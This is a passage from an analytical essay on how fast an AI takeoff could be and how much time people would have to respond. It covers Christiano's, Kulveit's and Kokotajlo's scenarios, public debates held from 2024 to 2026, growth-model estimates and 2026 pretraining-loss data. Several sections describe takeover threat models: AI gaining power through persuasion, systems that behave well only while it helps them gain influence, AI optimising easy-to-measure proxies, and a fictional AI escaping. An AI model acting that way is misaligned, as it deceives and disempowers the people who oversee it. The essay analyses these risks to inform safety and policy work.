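In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson separates capabilities takeoff, which is how quickly AI's abilities improve around human level, from impact takeoff, which is how quickly its effects on the world grow. Christiano's test measures impact, but the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks it measures the wrong impact, because the point of no return matters most and could come years before or after the economy speeds up.

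He gave several reasons why it might come first. AI can transform the economy only once it is cheaper than the workers it replaces and companies have designed products and built factories. A single very capable system might be enough to gain political power, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. It might not need to seize power at first. If only a small group of worried researchers were trying to stop it, it could help convince governments that the researchers were wrong. Rival governments might also keep their best AI secret, so that it never reached the market.

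In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a government uses most of its country's computing power to build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI quickly overcomes its opponents through persuasion, and people lose their chance to stop it almost immediately. But because the AI is so expensive and still restricted, world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, so the takeoff counts as slow under Christiano's test.

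Kokotajlo also pointed out that by 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, which he thought was already hard to reverse. Yet world output seemed to be on much the same path as before, and its growth picked up strongly only around 1850. Christiano replied that growth in the leading countries had already become unusual. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, which was fast for the time, and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo conceded that the example supported him less than he had thought, but the exchange also suggests that growth can accelerate in a few places without this being obvious in figures for the whole world.

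Measured output might also barely distinguish a large technological change from a much larger one, for purely statistical reasons. Suppose AI makes half the goods in the economy ten times cheaper and leaves the price of the other half unchanged. A basket of all these goods then costs 55% of what it did. If the first half becomes ten thousand times cheaper instead, the basket still costs just over 50%. A forum commenter made this argument with a similar example.

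Kokotajlo would instead judge a takeoff by the conditions leading up to the point of no return, such as whether smaller failures had given people a chance to learn, whether many different groups had advanced AI, and how widely people understood the danger. These conditions are harder to measure than economic output, but they have much more to do with whether people could respond. Christiano's test is useful for settling whether the economy will change gradually, but it is a poor guide to how much time people would have to prevent a disaster.

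### Losing control without a sudden jump

Gradualists don't necessarily feel safer. Arnold found Christiano's scenario potentially more frightening than Yudkowsky's, because the situation would keep changing and nobody could plan around a single decisive moment. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano described two ways humanity could lose control, and wrote that he was scared even if people had several years.

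In the first, AI becomes very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. It is easier to reduce the number of crimes people report than to prevent crime, and easier to make voters feel that a law helps them than to write one that does. A police force that uses AI to lower its reported crime rate might eventually hide its failures and suppress complaints. For a while, people notice such problems and choose better measures. As the systems become more complicated, people need AI to notice the problems and choose the measures, and that AI also pursues a goal that is easy to measure. Christiano thought there might never be a point at which everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

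His second account ends much more abruptly. Some AI systems come to seek influence, and they behave well as long as that helps them gain it. People fix the small failures they see, so there may never be a medium-sized failure that provokes a serious response. Eventually society depends so heavily on these systems that it couldn't recover if many of them failed together. A war or a cyberattack then sets off a rapid chain of failures. People would experience the final loss of control as sudden, even without a jump in AI's abilities.

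*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process that doesn't require any AI to seek power. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need human work. Even brutal governments have had to keep enough people alive and working to function. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century. If AI did nearly all the work, most of that money would no longer go to workers, and a government funded by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

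People might not feel poorer at first. Kulveit and colleagues describe a stage in which the economy booms and people still benefit through investments or government payments, while AI makes more and more of the decisions. In a more extreme version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can no longer afford basic necessities.

### Whether people could reverse a slow decline

If all this takes decades, people should have time to notice and change course. Jedlička (2026) develops this objection most fully in *Why do we need social singularity?* He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include the feedback that worsens the danger but leave out the feedback that would restrain it. The society they describe slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas real societies argue about new technologies, organise against them and sometimes fight over them. The fear of losing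 control could itself cause a political upheaval long before AI was able to take over. AI's spread might then diverge between countries, stop or reverse.

A related objection is that these accounts have to show more than people depending on AI or temporarily handing decisions to it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. A country that lets AI run its power grid depends on it, but its engineers might still be able to take back control.

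Kulveit and colleagues reply that the pressures on different institutions reinforce one another. If voters want a law that protects human jobs, companies that have grown rich by replacing workers can spend some of their profits lobbying against it and changing public opinion. A company that insists on close human supervision loses business to one that doesn't. Christiano expected similar pressure between countries. Some states might "really put on the brakes", but they would soon fall behind economically and militarily.

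People might also notice too late. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control could decline so subtly that nobody notices until people have already given up their authority. Even an obvious danger may not prompt a useful response. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky pointed out that Covid arrived in fairly predictable waves, yet regulators kept to their leisurely pace and rich countries stopped hurrying to build vaccine factories once they had enough doses for themselves.

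By the time people act, they may have lost the means to succeed. Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that once people have handed their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, they have no other way to get it done, and the AI system could also stop them from taking it back. A general strike would hardly matter in an economy where people do only 2% of the work.

Jedlička is right that opposition is likely and that it gets too little attention in these accounts. But opposition has to succeed while people still have bargaining power, and in enough countries that those that slow down don't fall behind. If the decline lasts thirty years, people might therefore be able to reverse it only in the first ten. Nobody knows when it would become irreversible, and Kulveit and colleagues make finding such tipping points one of their research priorities.

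## Recent public exchanges about sudden superintelligence

In some prominent exchanges since 2024 about whether superintelligence will arrive suddenly, critics and defenders largely missed the question of how sudden it would have to be to matter. In others, they addressed it directly. A few prominent exchanges can't show how common either pattern is.

### Superintelligence as an event

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that superintelligence is "not going to be an event". He said that people who fear an AI catastrophe imagine someone will discover the secret of intelligence and turn on a machine that takes over the world. He expected researchers to first build something about as smart as a cat or a parrot, then improve it step by step while learning how to give it guardrails. He thought human-level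 AI would take at least a decade and probably much more, because learning from video, memory, reasoning and planning each need further work before anyone can combine them.

That decade is the time from 2024 to human-level AI, not the length of a takeoff. LeCun didn't say how long the takeoff he was rejecting would last, but if a machine is superintelligent as soon as someone turns it on, the takeoff is instantaneous. That scenario is closer to Bostrom's case of a single missing insight than to the takeoff of "weeks or hours" that Yudkowsky described in 2008.

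LeCun expects developers to notice and fix guardrails that fail, much as engineers made jet engines reliable by refining them for decades. But the comparison is reassuring only if AI developers have a similar amount of time. If AI went from a parrot's level to far beyond a person's in three years, and making it safe also took decades, developers would run out of time even if progress were smooth.

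He also expects well-behaved AI systems to police any that go wrong, because no developer will get far ahead of the others. As evidence, he noted that other researchers had reproduced AlphaGo within three months. How much a three-month lead matters depends on the speed of progress. It would make the leader's AI about 9% more capable than its rivals' if capability doubles every two years, but eight times as capable if it doubles every month. Fridman, the host, suggested that gradual progress might still be rapid, but that people would be able to respond. LeCun answered with the example of AI assistants that filter out propaganda, but did not say what speed would be too fast.

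In April 2026 LeCun was still arguing that language models are a dead end for reaching human-level intelligence (Brown University, 2026). He wants to build systems with "world models", which predict what will happen after an action and can use that prediction to plan.

The view that language models will stall could also support a sudden takeoff. One commenter in a 2025 LessWrong discussion assumed they would stall, but only after companies had built enormous data centres for them. A researcher might then discover a better method, perhaps by copying the brain, and run it on all that hardware at once. The commenter thought the resulting AI could find an even better method and make a huge leap within 24 hours, or at most weeks.

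Another commenter replied that new methods take time to scale up. One recent technique rewards models for answers that a computer can check, and developers were taking about two years to bring it up to the scale of their earlier training. LeCun could also answer that human-level AI needs several advances rather than one secret. Still, anyone who thinks the industry is using the wrong method has to explain why the right one would improve slowly on hardware that already exists.

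### Whether the argument needs a fast takeoff

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier objected that the book depends on a fast takeoff but hardly defends it. She defined a fast takeoff as rapid, sharp progress from subhuman to superhuman ability on most or all intellectual tasks, but didn't specify how long this would take. She argued that if progress is continuous, even if it is relatively fast, people will have more than one chance to make superintelligence safe.

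Collier reported that Yudkowsky denied that his arguments depend on a fast takeoff, and she disagreed. Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, took Yudkowsky's side in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). In Yudkowsky and Soares's book, a fictional AI called Sable can't improve itself much until it has taken over. According to Harms, they wrote the story that way to show that the danger doesn't require an intelligence explosion. Harms imagines Yudkowsky saying that people would still fail even if progress were smooth for a decade, which is far longer than the "weeks or hours" Yudkowsky wrote about in 2008.

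Harms relies on the claim that people get only one try, rather than on speed. People would learn something from a weaker AI's failed takeover attempt, but they would still have no experience with an AI strong enough to succeed. Harms compares the situation to an asteroid that astronomers have spotted late. Engineers' knowledge of spacecraft is relevant, but if the only mission fails, they can't launch another. A weaker AI might also behave well only because plotting wouldn't yet get it anything, in which case people could infer little about its successors from that behaviour.

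Collier replied to this argument in the comments. She conceded that her strongest wording about an intelligence explosion had been inaccurate, and suggested that the real disagreement was over whether gradual progress gives people more than one try. She doubted that every misaligned superintelligence could take over the world. Biologists had told her that the bioengineering in such scenarios would probably require many rounds of slow, real-world experiments. There could therefore be a wide range of capability in which AI is better than human experts but still can't defeat everyone, and the outcome would depend on what people did while AI was in that range.

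This is a good reply to the book's claim that disaster is certain, but less reassuring about the danger itself, because AI could cross a wide range of ability in a few months. Neither Collier nor Harms estimated how long AI would stay in that range, or how long people would need to learn from it.

Collier also argued that the story depends on a sharp break, since Sable "quite literally wakes up overnight" wanting and able to escape. The book is closer in this respect to the popular overnight version than the older writings were. Sable's developers set it to think for sixteen hours overnight, and "A new sort of mind begins to think." Other commenters objected that earlier AIs in the book had already had thoughts about avoiding retraining, and that Sable's advantage came from three technical advances made by human engineers. Sable forms its plan during the sixteen-hour run, and the takeover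 itself takes months. The sixteen hours are not the time Sable takes to get from human level to far beyond it.

One participant doubted that there would ever be a single AI that people had to get right. They expected AI systems to take over more of the world's work gradually, with developers fixing each system's faults in the next one, as they had with Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot persona that became hostile to users. Another participant replied that people could pass the point of no return long before any visible takeover. Five years earlier, little of the stock market's value had depended on AI, but people in the same discussion were now saying that a ban on further development would probably crash the market. If this dependence keeps growing, a slow takeoff gives people more time to act but also increases the economic damage that acting would cause.

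### Fast progress and slow effects

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI's effects would spread gradually, as electricity's did. They wrote that they "reject 'fast takeoff' scenarios" but didn't say what speed counts as fast. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). Its forecasters expect AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, which is a forecast of when the loop will start, not how long it will last. They also agree that progress will be continuous, so they aren't defending the sudden jump that LeCun attacked.

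In Davidson's terms, Narayanan and Kapoor are estimating the speed of impact takeoff, while the AI Futures Project is mainly estimating the speed of capabilities takeoff. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they expect slow effects even if AI capabilities advance quickly, because benefits and risks arise when people use AI. The AI Futures Project is more concerned with AI companies, which can start using a new model immediately, and with governments and armies. It thinks the most aggressive adopters will determine how fast things go.

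The AI Futures Project even disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about how quickly people are adopting AI now. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

Their disagreement about learning is more useful. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a game-playing program could teach itself in a few hours, while self-driving cars needed over two decades of development because mistakes on the road are dangerous. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It concludes that AI learns slowly because it needs so much data, and that this could change. The reply is a good reason not to treat twenty years as a fixed limit, though the comparison is a little unfair because teenagers already have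 years of experience moving around in the physical world.

The AI Futures Project touches on how fast a takeoff would be too fast when it discusses control, meaning methods that keep an AI from doing harm even if it has the wrong goals. It expects these methods to work while AI is close to human level and values them for "buying us time" to find better ones, but it doesn't say how much time that would take. Narayanan and Kapoor see less need for an estimate because they think control isn't particularly hard.

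The AI Futures Project also complained that it couldn't get Narayanan and Kapoor to commit to dates. It guessed that they had 50 to 100 years in mind, based on their comparison with the gap between industrialisation and electrification. Narayanan and Kapoor responded that detailed scenarios for later decades are only meaningful to people who already expect superintelligence. Their response doesn't address the argument in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, that a transformation could be slow and still be unlike anything earlier technologies brought about. They accept that their framework may eventually need revision, but consider that time too distant to prepare for.

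In November 2025 the two groups published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed on a starting point, "strong AGI", which they defined as AI that can learn, adapt, act independently and cooperate at least as well as top humans. Until then, they expect AI to be a fairly normal technology. Both groups agree that things will not be normal if companies build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade. But they didn't set an end point or say how long the rapid progress would last. Narayanan and Kapoor think that building strong AGI will itself require slow feedback from the real world, so much of the delay they expect comes before takeoff would begin.

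Everyone who signed the statement agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and that the public should learn quickly about new capabilities and safety incidents. Secrecy would leave less time to correct problems. If a company hid the first six months of a nine-month takeoff, everyone else would have three months to respond. The statement doesn't estimate how much time they would need.

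### A few years or several decades

Narayanan was more specific in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a conversation with Ajeya Cotra about how long the transition might last and whether people could respond in time. Cotra worries that companies will use AI almost entirely for AI research, as in the fast view she later described. She thinks there is a good chance the transition will take "a short few years", too short for a robust policy response. She also believes AI could reach a level at which people should stop unless they have safeguards that "might take years to implement".

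Cotra compares how long the transition would take with how long the safeguards would take, which the other exchanges don't do. If the transition takes three years and the safeguards take four, for example, starting work on the safeguards on the first day of the transition would still be too late. Cotra didn't give precise figures or say which safeguards she meant, but her argument doesn't depend on an overnight takeoff.

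Narayanan expects AI to transform the economy over decades, whatever happens inside AI companies. He thinks there will be clear early warnings, and that if there aren't, it will most likely be because people failed to measure the right things. He wants society to meet weak versions of each danger first and build up defences, as an immune system does. He described a computer security contest run by DARPA, the American military research agency, in which automated systems had to defend themselves in seconds instead of days or weeks. He said defenders need that speed to have the advantage.

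Cotra noticed that she and Narayanan were using different end points. Narayanan was thinking about when AI would change nearly every industry, including the most cautious ones. Cotra was asking where the first explosive consequences would appear, especially from illegal uses that regulation wouldn't slow down. AI could take decades to change nearly every industry and still have explosive consequences within a few years.

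Cotra pressed this point by asking what should happen if a trial found that AI could already talk random high-school students through making smallpox. Narayanan hoped that regular testing would give warning before AI reached that stage, and he would rather have suppliers screen orders for dangerous materials than pause AI development. When she asked what to do if the warning didn't come, he accepted that some kind of pause could be justified if strong evidence supported it and attackers couldn't use freely available models instead.

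Narayanan also said he might change his mind if AI companies began to let AI lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move large amounts of money. He would consider that very strong evidence that the effects could reach everyone else suddenly. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI now does are a step toward such evidence, although they don't measure authority over money or staff. In an October 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Cotra again called for early warning systems and for companies to be more open about what their AI can do.

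### Whether ten years would be enough

MIRI argued against building superintelligence in *The Problem* (2025). In the discussion that followed, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed a hypothetical ten-year pause in which people had AGI and could use it to work out how to make superintelligence safe. He understood Yudkowsky to believe that humanity would still lose, and he disagreed. Since the pause would come between AGI and superintelligence, he was in effect asking whether a ten-year takeoff would be slow enough.

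One commenter thought Shlegeris had made Yudkowsky sound too pessimistic. The commenter suggested that Yudkowsky would probably still bet on humanity losing, but would give it noticeably better odds. Humanity could still lose because researchers might not do what was necessary to keep AI under control for all ten years, and because AI companies didn't seem to be working on the philosophical problems that Yudkowsky considers essential. The commenter saw about a 60% chance that safety requires this philosophical work, and thought people could hand only part of it to AI. If each step of the work depends on the one before, a million extra AI researchers may not speed it up much.

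Another participant thought it natural to spend a thousand years on careful research when the alternative might be extinction. By that standard, three years and ten years are both emergencies. Shlegeris replied that a thousand years might be ideal, but a ten-year pause could still be by far the best realistic option. He also objected to calling a much longer pause necessary just because it would be wise. If there is a 15% chance that safety takes a very long time, it may make sense to concentrate on the other 85% of cases.

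The commenters were guessing at Yudkowsky's view, and nobody derived the ten years or the thousand from a list of tasks. But they agreed on what they were timing, though not on whether it would be long enough.

### The durations compared

| Exchange | What the critic attacked | What the defender defended | Same start and end? | Time people would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun on the Lex Fridman Podcast, 2024 | A machine that is superintelligent once someone turns it on | No defender took part | Not discussed | Decades for jet engines; no figure for AI |
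| Collier and Harms, 2025 | A sharp rise from subhuman to superhuman; no figure | Danger even if progress is smooth for a decade | No; Harms's end point is an AI able to take over | No figure |
| Narayanan and Kapoor and the AI Futures Project, 2025 | "Fast takeoff"; no figure | Rapid but continuous progress; no duration given | They later agreed on a start but not an end | No figure |
| Cotra and Narayanan, 2025 | A transition within a few years | A transition within a few years | No; first explosive consequences or change across the economy | Perhaps years for safeguards; seconds for automated cyber defence |
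| Shlegeris and commenters, 2025 | The claim that ten years with AGI wouldn't be enough | Ten years is probably too short | Yes, AGI to superintelligence | From ten years to a thousand |

The criticism that people argue about suddenness without saying what speed would matter applies well to LeCun's interview. It applies only partly to Collier and Harms, who found a real disagreement about whether people get a second try, though neither gave a timescale. It doesn't apply to Cotra and Narayanan or to the discussion of a ten-year pause, although nobody there estimated the total time correction would take.

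## How long a takeoff could last, on present models and evidence

Recent estimates of takeoff duration mostly come from a model that economists use for innovation, in which research produces better technology. The hard part is estimating how much improvement a given amount of research yields. Forecasters usually apply the model to AI software, meaning the algorithms and training methods but not the chips. They measure progress by how much less computing power a company needs to reach the same level of ability.

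### How quickly the doublings shorten

The most important number in the model is *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. If a company doubles its research input every year and its software efficiency doubles every eight months, *r* is 1.5. If efficiency doubles only every two years, *r* is 0.5.

While people do the research, a low *r* just means that progress takes more effort. Once AI does the research, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, which doubles the research input. If *r* is exactly 1, the extra research just offsets the growing difficulty of finding improvements, and software keeps doubling at the same pace. If *r* is above 1, each doubling arrives sooner than the last. If it is below 1, each doubling takes longer and the feedback loop weakens.

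The growth equation that Ord discusses behaves in the same way. With *A* for software efficiency, it becomes

*dA/dt = A^r*

in units that make the constant equal to 1. The growth rate is then *A^(r−1)*, so each doubling takes 2^−(r−1) times as long as the one before. That is 87% as long at *r* = 1.2 and half as long at *r* = 2. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. If the first takes four months, the equation gives these times:

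| *r* | Time for ten doublings | Time for the tenth alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 81 months | 14 months |
| 1 | 40 months | 4 months |
| 1.2 | 23 months | 5 weeks |
| 2 | 8 months | 6 hours |

A takeoff can accelerate without happening overnight. Even at *r* = 2, where growth accelerates sharply, the whole rise takes eight months. To fit it into an eight-hour night, the first doubling would have to take about four hours instead of four months, making it about 730 times faster.

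The six hours in the last row are hard to believe, because a company would have to design, train and start using a system twice as efficient in that time. The equation also overstates the speed of progress at high values of *r*. At *r* = 2, it assumes that doubling the number of researchers immediately makes progress four times as fast, although in practice they would often duplicate one another's work. In a more conservative version, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, and *r* affects only how quickly improvements become harder to find. Ten doublings then take about 25 months at *r* = 1.2 and 13 months at *r* = 2.

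*r* also doesn't have to stay constant. If it stays at 1.2 for five doublings and then drops below 1, the first equation gives a 32-fold gain in about fifteen months, followed by slower and slower progress. Thorstad's argument about diminishing returns allows a short burst like this.

### Estimates from Davidson, Forethought and the AI Futures Project

Tom Davidson's compute-centric model, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of tasks and AI that could do all of them. To estimate that time, Davidson simulates how quickly better software, better chips and more spending on training would increase effective computing power. If getting from the first to the second takes a thousandfold increase, for example, and that power grows tenfold a year, takeoff lasts three years. If AI's help raises growth to a hundredfold a year,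 it lasts eighteen months.

Bio Anchors, an earlier forecasting model, assumed that hardware would improve at a steady exponential rate. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* explains that Davidson's model instead makes progress depend on spending, which rises as AGI approaches. His model also assumes that AGI will come from improving and scaling up the kind of system companies already build. It therefore doesn't cover a researcher finding a quite different method and running it on existing data centres, which is one of the more plausible routes to a sudden jump.

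Davidson's "takeoff" ends when AI can do 100% of tasks. That is roughly human-level AI, which is about where a takeoff in the usual sense begins. A duration from his model therefore isn't comparable to Bostrom's months or Yudkowsky's weeks, which cover the rise after that point.

Daniel Eth and Davidson studied that later stretch in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They found that AI software has probably been improving faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which in their model puts *r* above 1. If so, the first AI systems able to fully automate AI development could produce dramatically more advanced ones "within months", even if the company gets no more chips. This is probably the most direct case for a takeoff lasting less than a year, and it doesn't require the AI to seize computers or build factories.

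However, the evidence for *r* comes from years when people did the research. AI companies were hiring more people and also buying more chips, which let them run more experiments. If much of the improvement came from those experiments, adding AI researchers without adding chips would achieve less than the historical record suggests.

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) gave the best-known schedule, in which the takeoff fills 2027. They later explained that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, but that their medians were somewhat later. In a forecast with a long tail of later dates, 2027 can be the most likely year even if the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 is well below half.

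The group has since repeatedly compared the scenario with events. In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate of the pace of measured progress from 65% to 75% of the scenario's pace. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a range of 70 to 90%. If the takeoff slowed in the same proportion, it would last sixteen months at 75%, instead of the scenario's twelve, and between thirteen and seventeen months over the August range.

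These calculations assume that whatever held back progress in 2025 and 2026 would hold back the feedback loop just as much. But Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow, which would slow progress, while automation would speed it up.

The AI Futures Project has also built a mathematical model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), that forecasts when takeoff will begin and how it will go, and lets readers change its assumptions. Much of what changed in 2026 concerned when takeoff would begin. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using it for coding.

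By November the forecast dates were much earlier. Lifland and colleagues expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They defined such a researcher as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. If both arrive in 2027, they will be at most a year apart, and probably much less.

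They also ran a simple model of Davidson's, which predicted superintelligence in about a year if software improvements alone can sustain an explosion. That year started in November 2026, before anyone had built a superhuman AI researcher. If such a researcher arrived in June 2027 and superintelligence followed in November 2027, the takeoff from one to the other would last five months.

These are the most detailed public forecasts, but events had just surprised the forecasters. They calculated from METR's report that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the version of their model that expected the fastest progress had given that less than a 4% chance. The model had underestimated the speedup, which is a reason to take short takeoffs more seriously. The error is also a reason not to treat the difference between, say, eight months and fourteen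 as meaningful.

Christiano, the leading gradualist of the earlier debate, had also become alarmed. Mowshowitz reports that in November 2026 Christiano expected very rapid progress very soon and thought AI might take over within six to twelve months. That range is again counted from the time of the forecast, and it is compatible with Christiano's older picture, in which a long, visible buildup ends in very short doubling times.

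### Experiments, training runs and chips

Growth models leave out delays unless the modeller adds them. AI researchers need computing power for experiments as well as for thinking, and Eth and Davidson accept that a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once. If a company's AI workforce grows a hundredfold while its chips stay the same, most of the new researchers will have to wait to run experiments.

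AI researchers could use the wait to choose better experiments. Forecasters call this skill research taste, and Lifland's median estimate in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* is that a top researcher's taste is worth about four times a median researcher's. Halstead cites early tests by P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, matched expert humans at it, though only on tasks whose answers the testers could check. More efficient software also reduces the computing power that many experiments need. These arguments make it likely that progress would speed up on fixed hardware, but they don't show that it would do so in proportion to the number of AI researchers, as the simple equation assumes.

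Training takes time too. A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of data, a stage called pretraining. Developers then improve it in later stages, including reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers and actions. Outsiders usually estimate that a company's largest training runs last three or four months, according to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a thread on LessWrong. Only two complete three-month runs fit into eight months, so a thousandfold gain in that time would require each run to improve on the previous one by a factor of about 32.

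A company could instead use its gains to develop models faster. If a new algorithm halves the computing power needed to train a model, the company can train an equally good one in half the time. It can also improve an existing model without repeating its pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which predicted text about equally well after pretraining but had capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

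So training time doesn't set a firm minimum of three months per improvement, but it still counts heavily against a takeoff of hours. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added a previously omitted delay to its model: the time a company needs to train new models with its improved methods. This made the forecast takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

Halstead suspected that other delays were still missing, since real AI research has many more interacting steps than any model of it. So in a quarter of his simulations, he set a minimum of six months between the automated coder and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. He chose six months by judgement rather than deriving it from a list of steps. Still, his reasoning is sound, because an overlooked delay of a few weeks would barely lengthen a five-year takeoff but would make a five-day one several times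 longer.

Companies take years to build a chip factory, which would severely limit a takeoff that needed much more hardware. A software explosion would be less affected, at least until the easy improvements ran out. After that, growth would depend more on how quickly companies could add chips.

AI may also speed up the design and production of chips. Lifland shortened his takeoff estimates partly for this reason, and Halstead thought that including it would make takeoffs of five years or more quite unlikely. Halstead therefore capped each simulated takeoff at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with equal probability for each of the four options. Adjusting for hardware mainly removes the slowest takeoffs from these forecasts, while adjusting for training time and unknown delays removes the fastest.

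### Progress measured in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published measurements of how well its models predict text after pretraining, which gave outsiders an unusually direct view of its progress (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that this would help competitors, but thought shared safety measures were too urgent to wait. He wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on these measurements, that they won't cross until they can understand and monitor AI better.

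The measure is called pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so it is 0.69 at 50% and 0.51 at 60%. The model's score is the average loss over a long text, and lower is better.

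*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses figures that OpenAI produced for METR on 13 models since GPT-3.5. All were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next piece of code rose by about 2% a year before that date and by about 17% a year after it.

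The sevenfold increase doesn't show that AI itself is becoming more capable seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly over that period, mostly through later training and the shift to models that reason at length before answering. Pretraining loss missed most of that progress, so the old slope was nearly flat, and even a modest new slope looks very steep by comparison.

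gw offers an ordinary explanation for the break. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and OpenAI had reportedly struggled to scale up pretraining during those two years. The company may simply have fixed the problem, applied everything its staff had learned in the meantime, and used computing power that was already waiting. If that is right, loss should fall more slowly once the backlog runs out. If AI researchers are driving the change, the fast decline should continue or steepen. With less than a year of data since the break, both explanations remain possible.

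The measurement could also be flawed. Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small. Models also split text into pieces differently, and longer pieces are harder to predict, so changing how text is split can change the score. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the acceleration, and nobody has shown that it does.

Anthropic responded on 4 December with its own loss curve, which also falls over time, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning, and he sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Under such a limit, as Lorica summarises the argument, companies could put more effort into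 reinforcement learning or use the time to find better ways to train.

Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress the measure misses. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed loss rose about half as fast as capability at the overall frontier, with a plausible range of 35 to 75%. On that estimate, a company whose loss stopped falling would still advance at about half speed. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' private models.

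In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that companies already have pretrained models good enough to reach a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone. In that case, a takeoff could begin without any further fall in pretraining loss. They also warn that companies that obey a limit but keep discovering better algorithms will build up a stock of unused improvements. A company that then broke the limit could catch up very quickly, so a badly designed slowdown might end in a faster takeoff.

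Broader measures of ability have accelerated too, but by less. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist examined scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, each only once. The blogger suspects that Anthropic's speedup came from reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's had a year earlier, though many people attribute Anthropic's to AI helping with research.

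This is a serious alternative, because a one-off change in method leaves progress faster but steady, while a feedback loop should keep accelerating it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives some support to a one-off change, since one of the four metrics it examined, based on unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools on those problems, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on.

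Direct estimates of how much AI helps researchers differ widely. The August update cites a METR study that found programmers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, though METR thought this too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In an internal survey in April, Anthropic's employees put the average boost at about four times. They merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. From this, Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that coding agents make each researcher more than twice as productive. An eightfold rise in code could therefore come with a much smaller rise in useful research.

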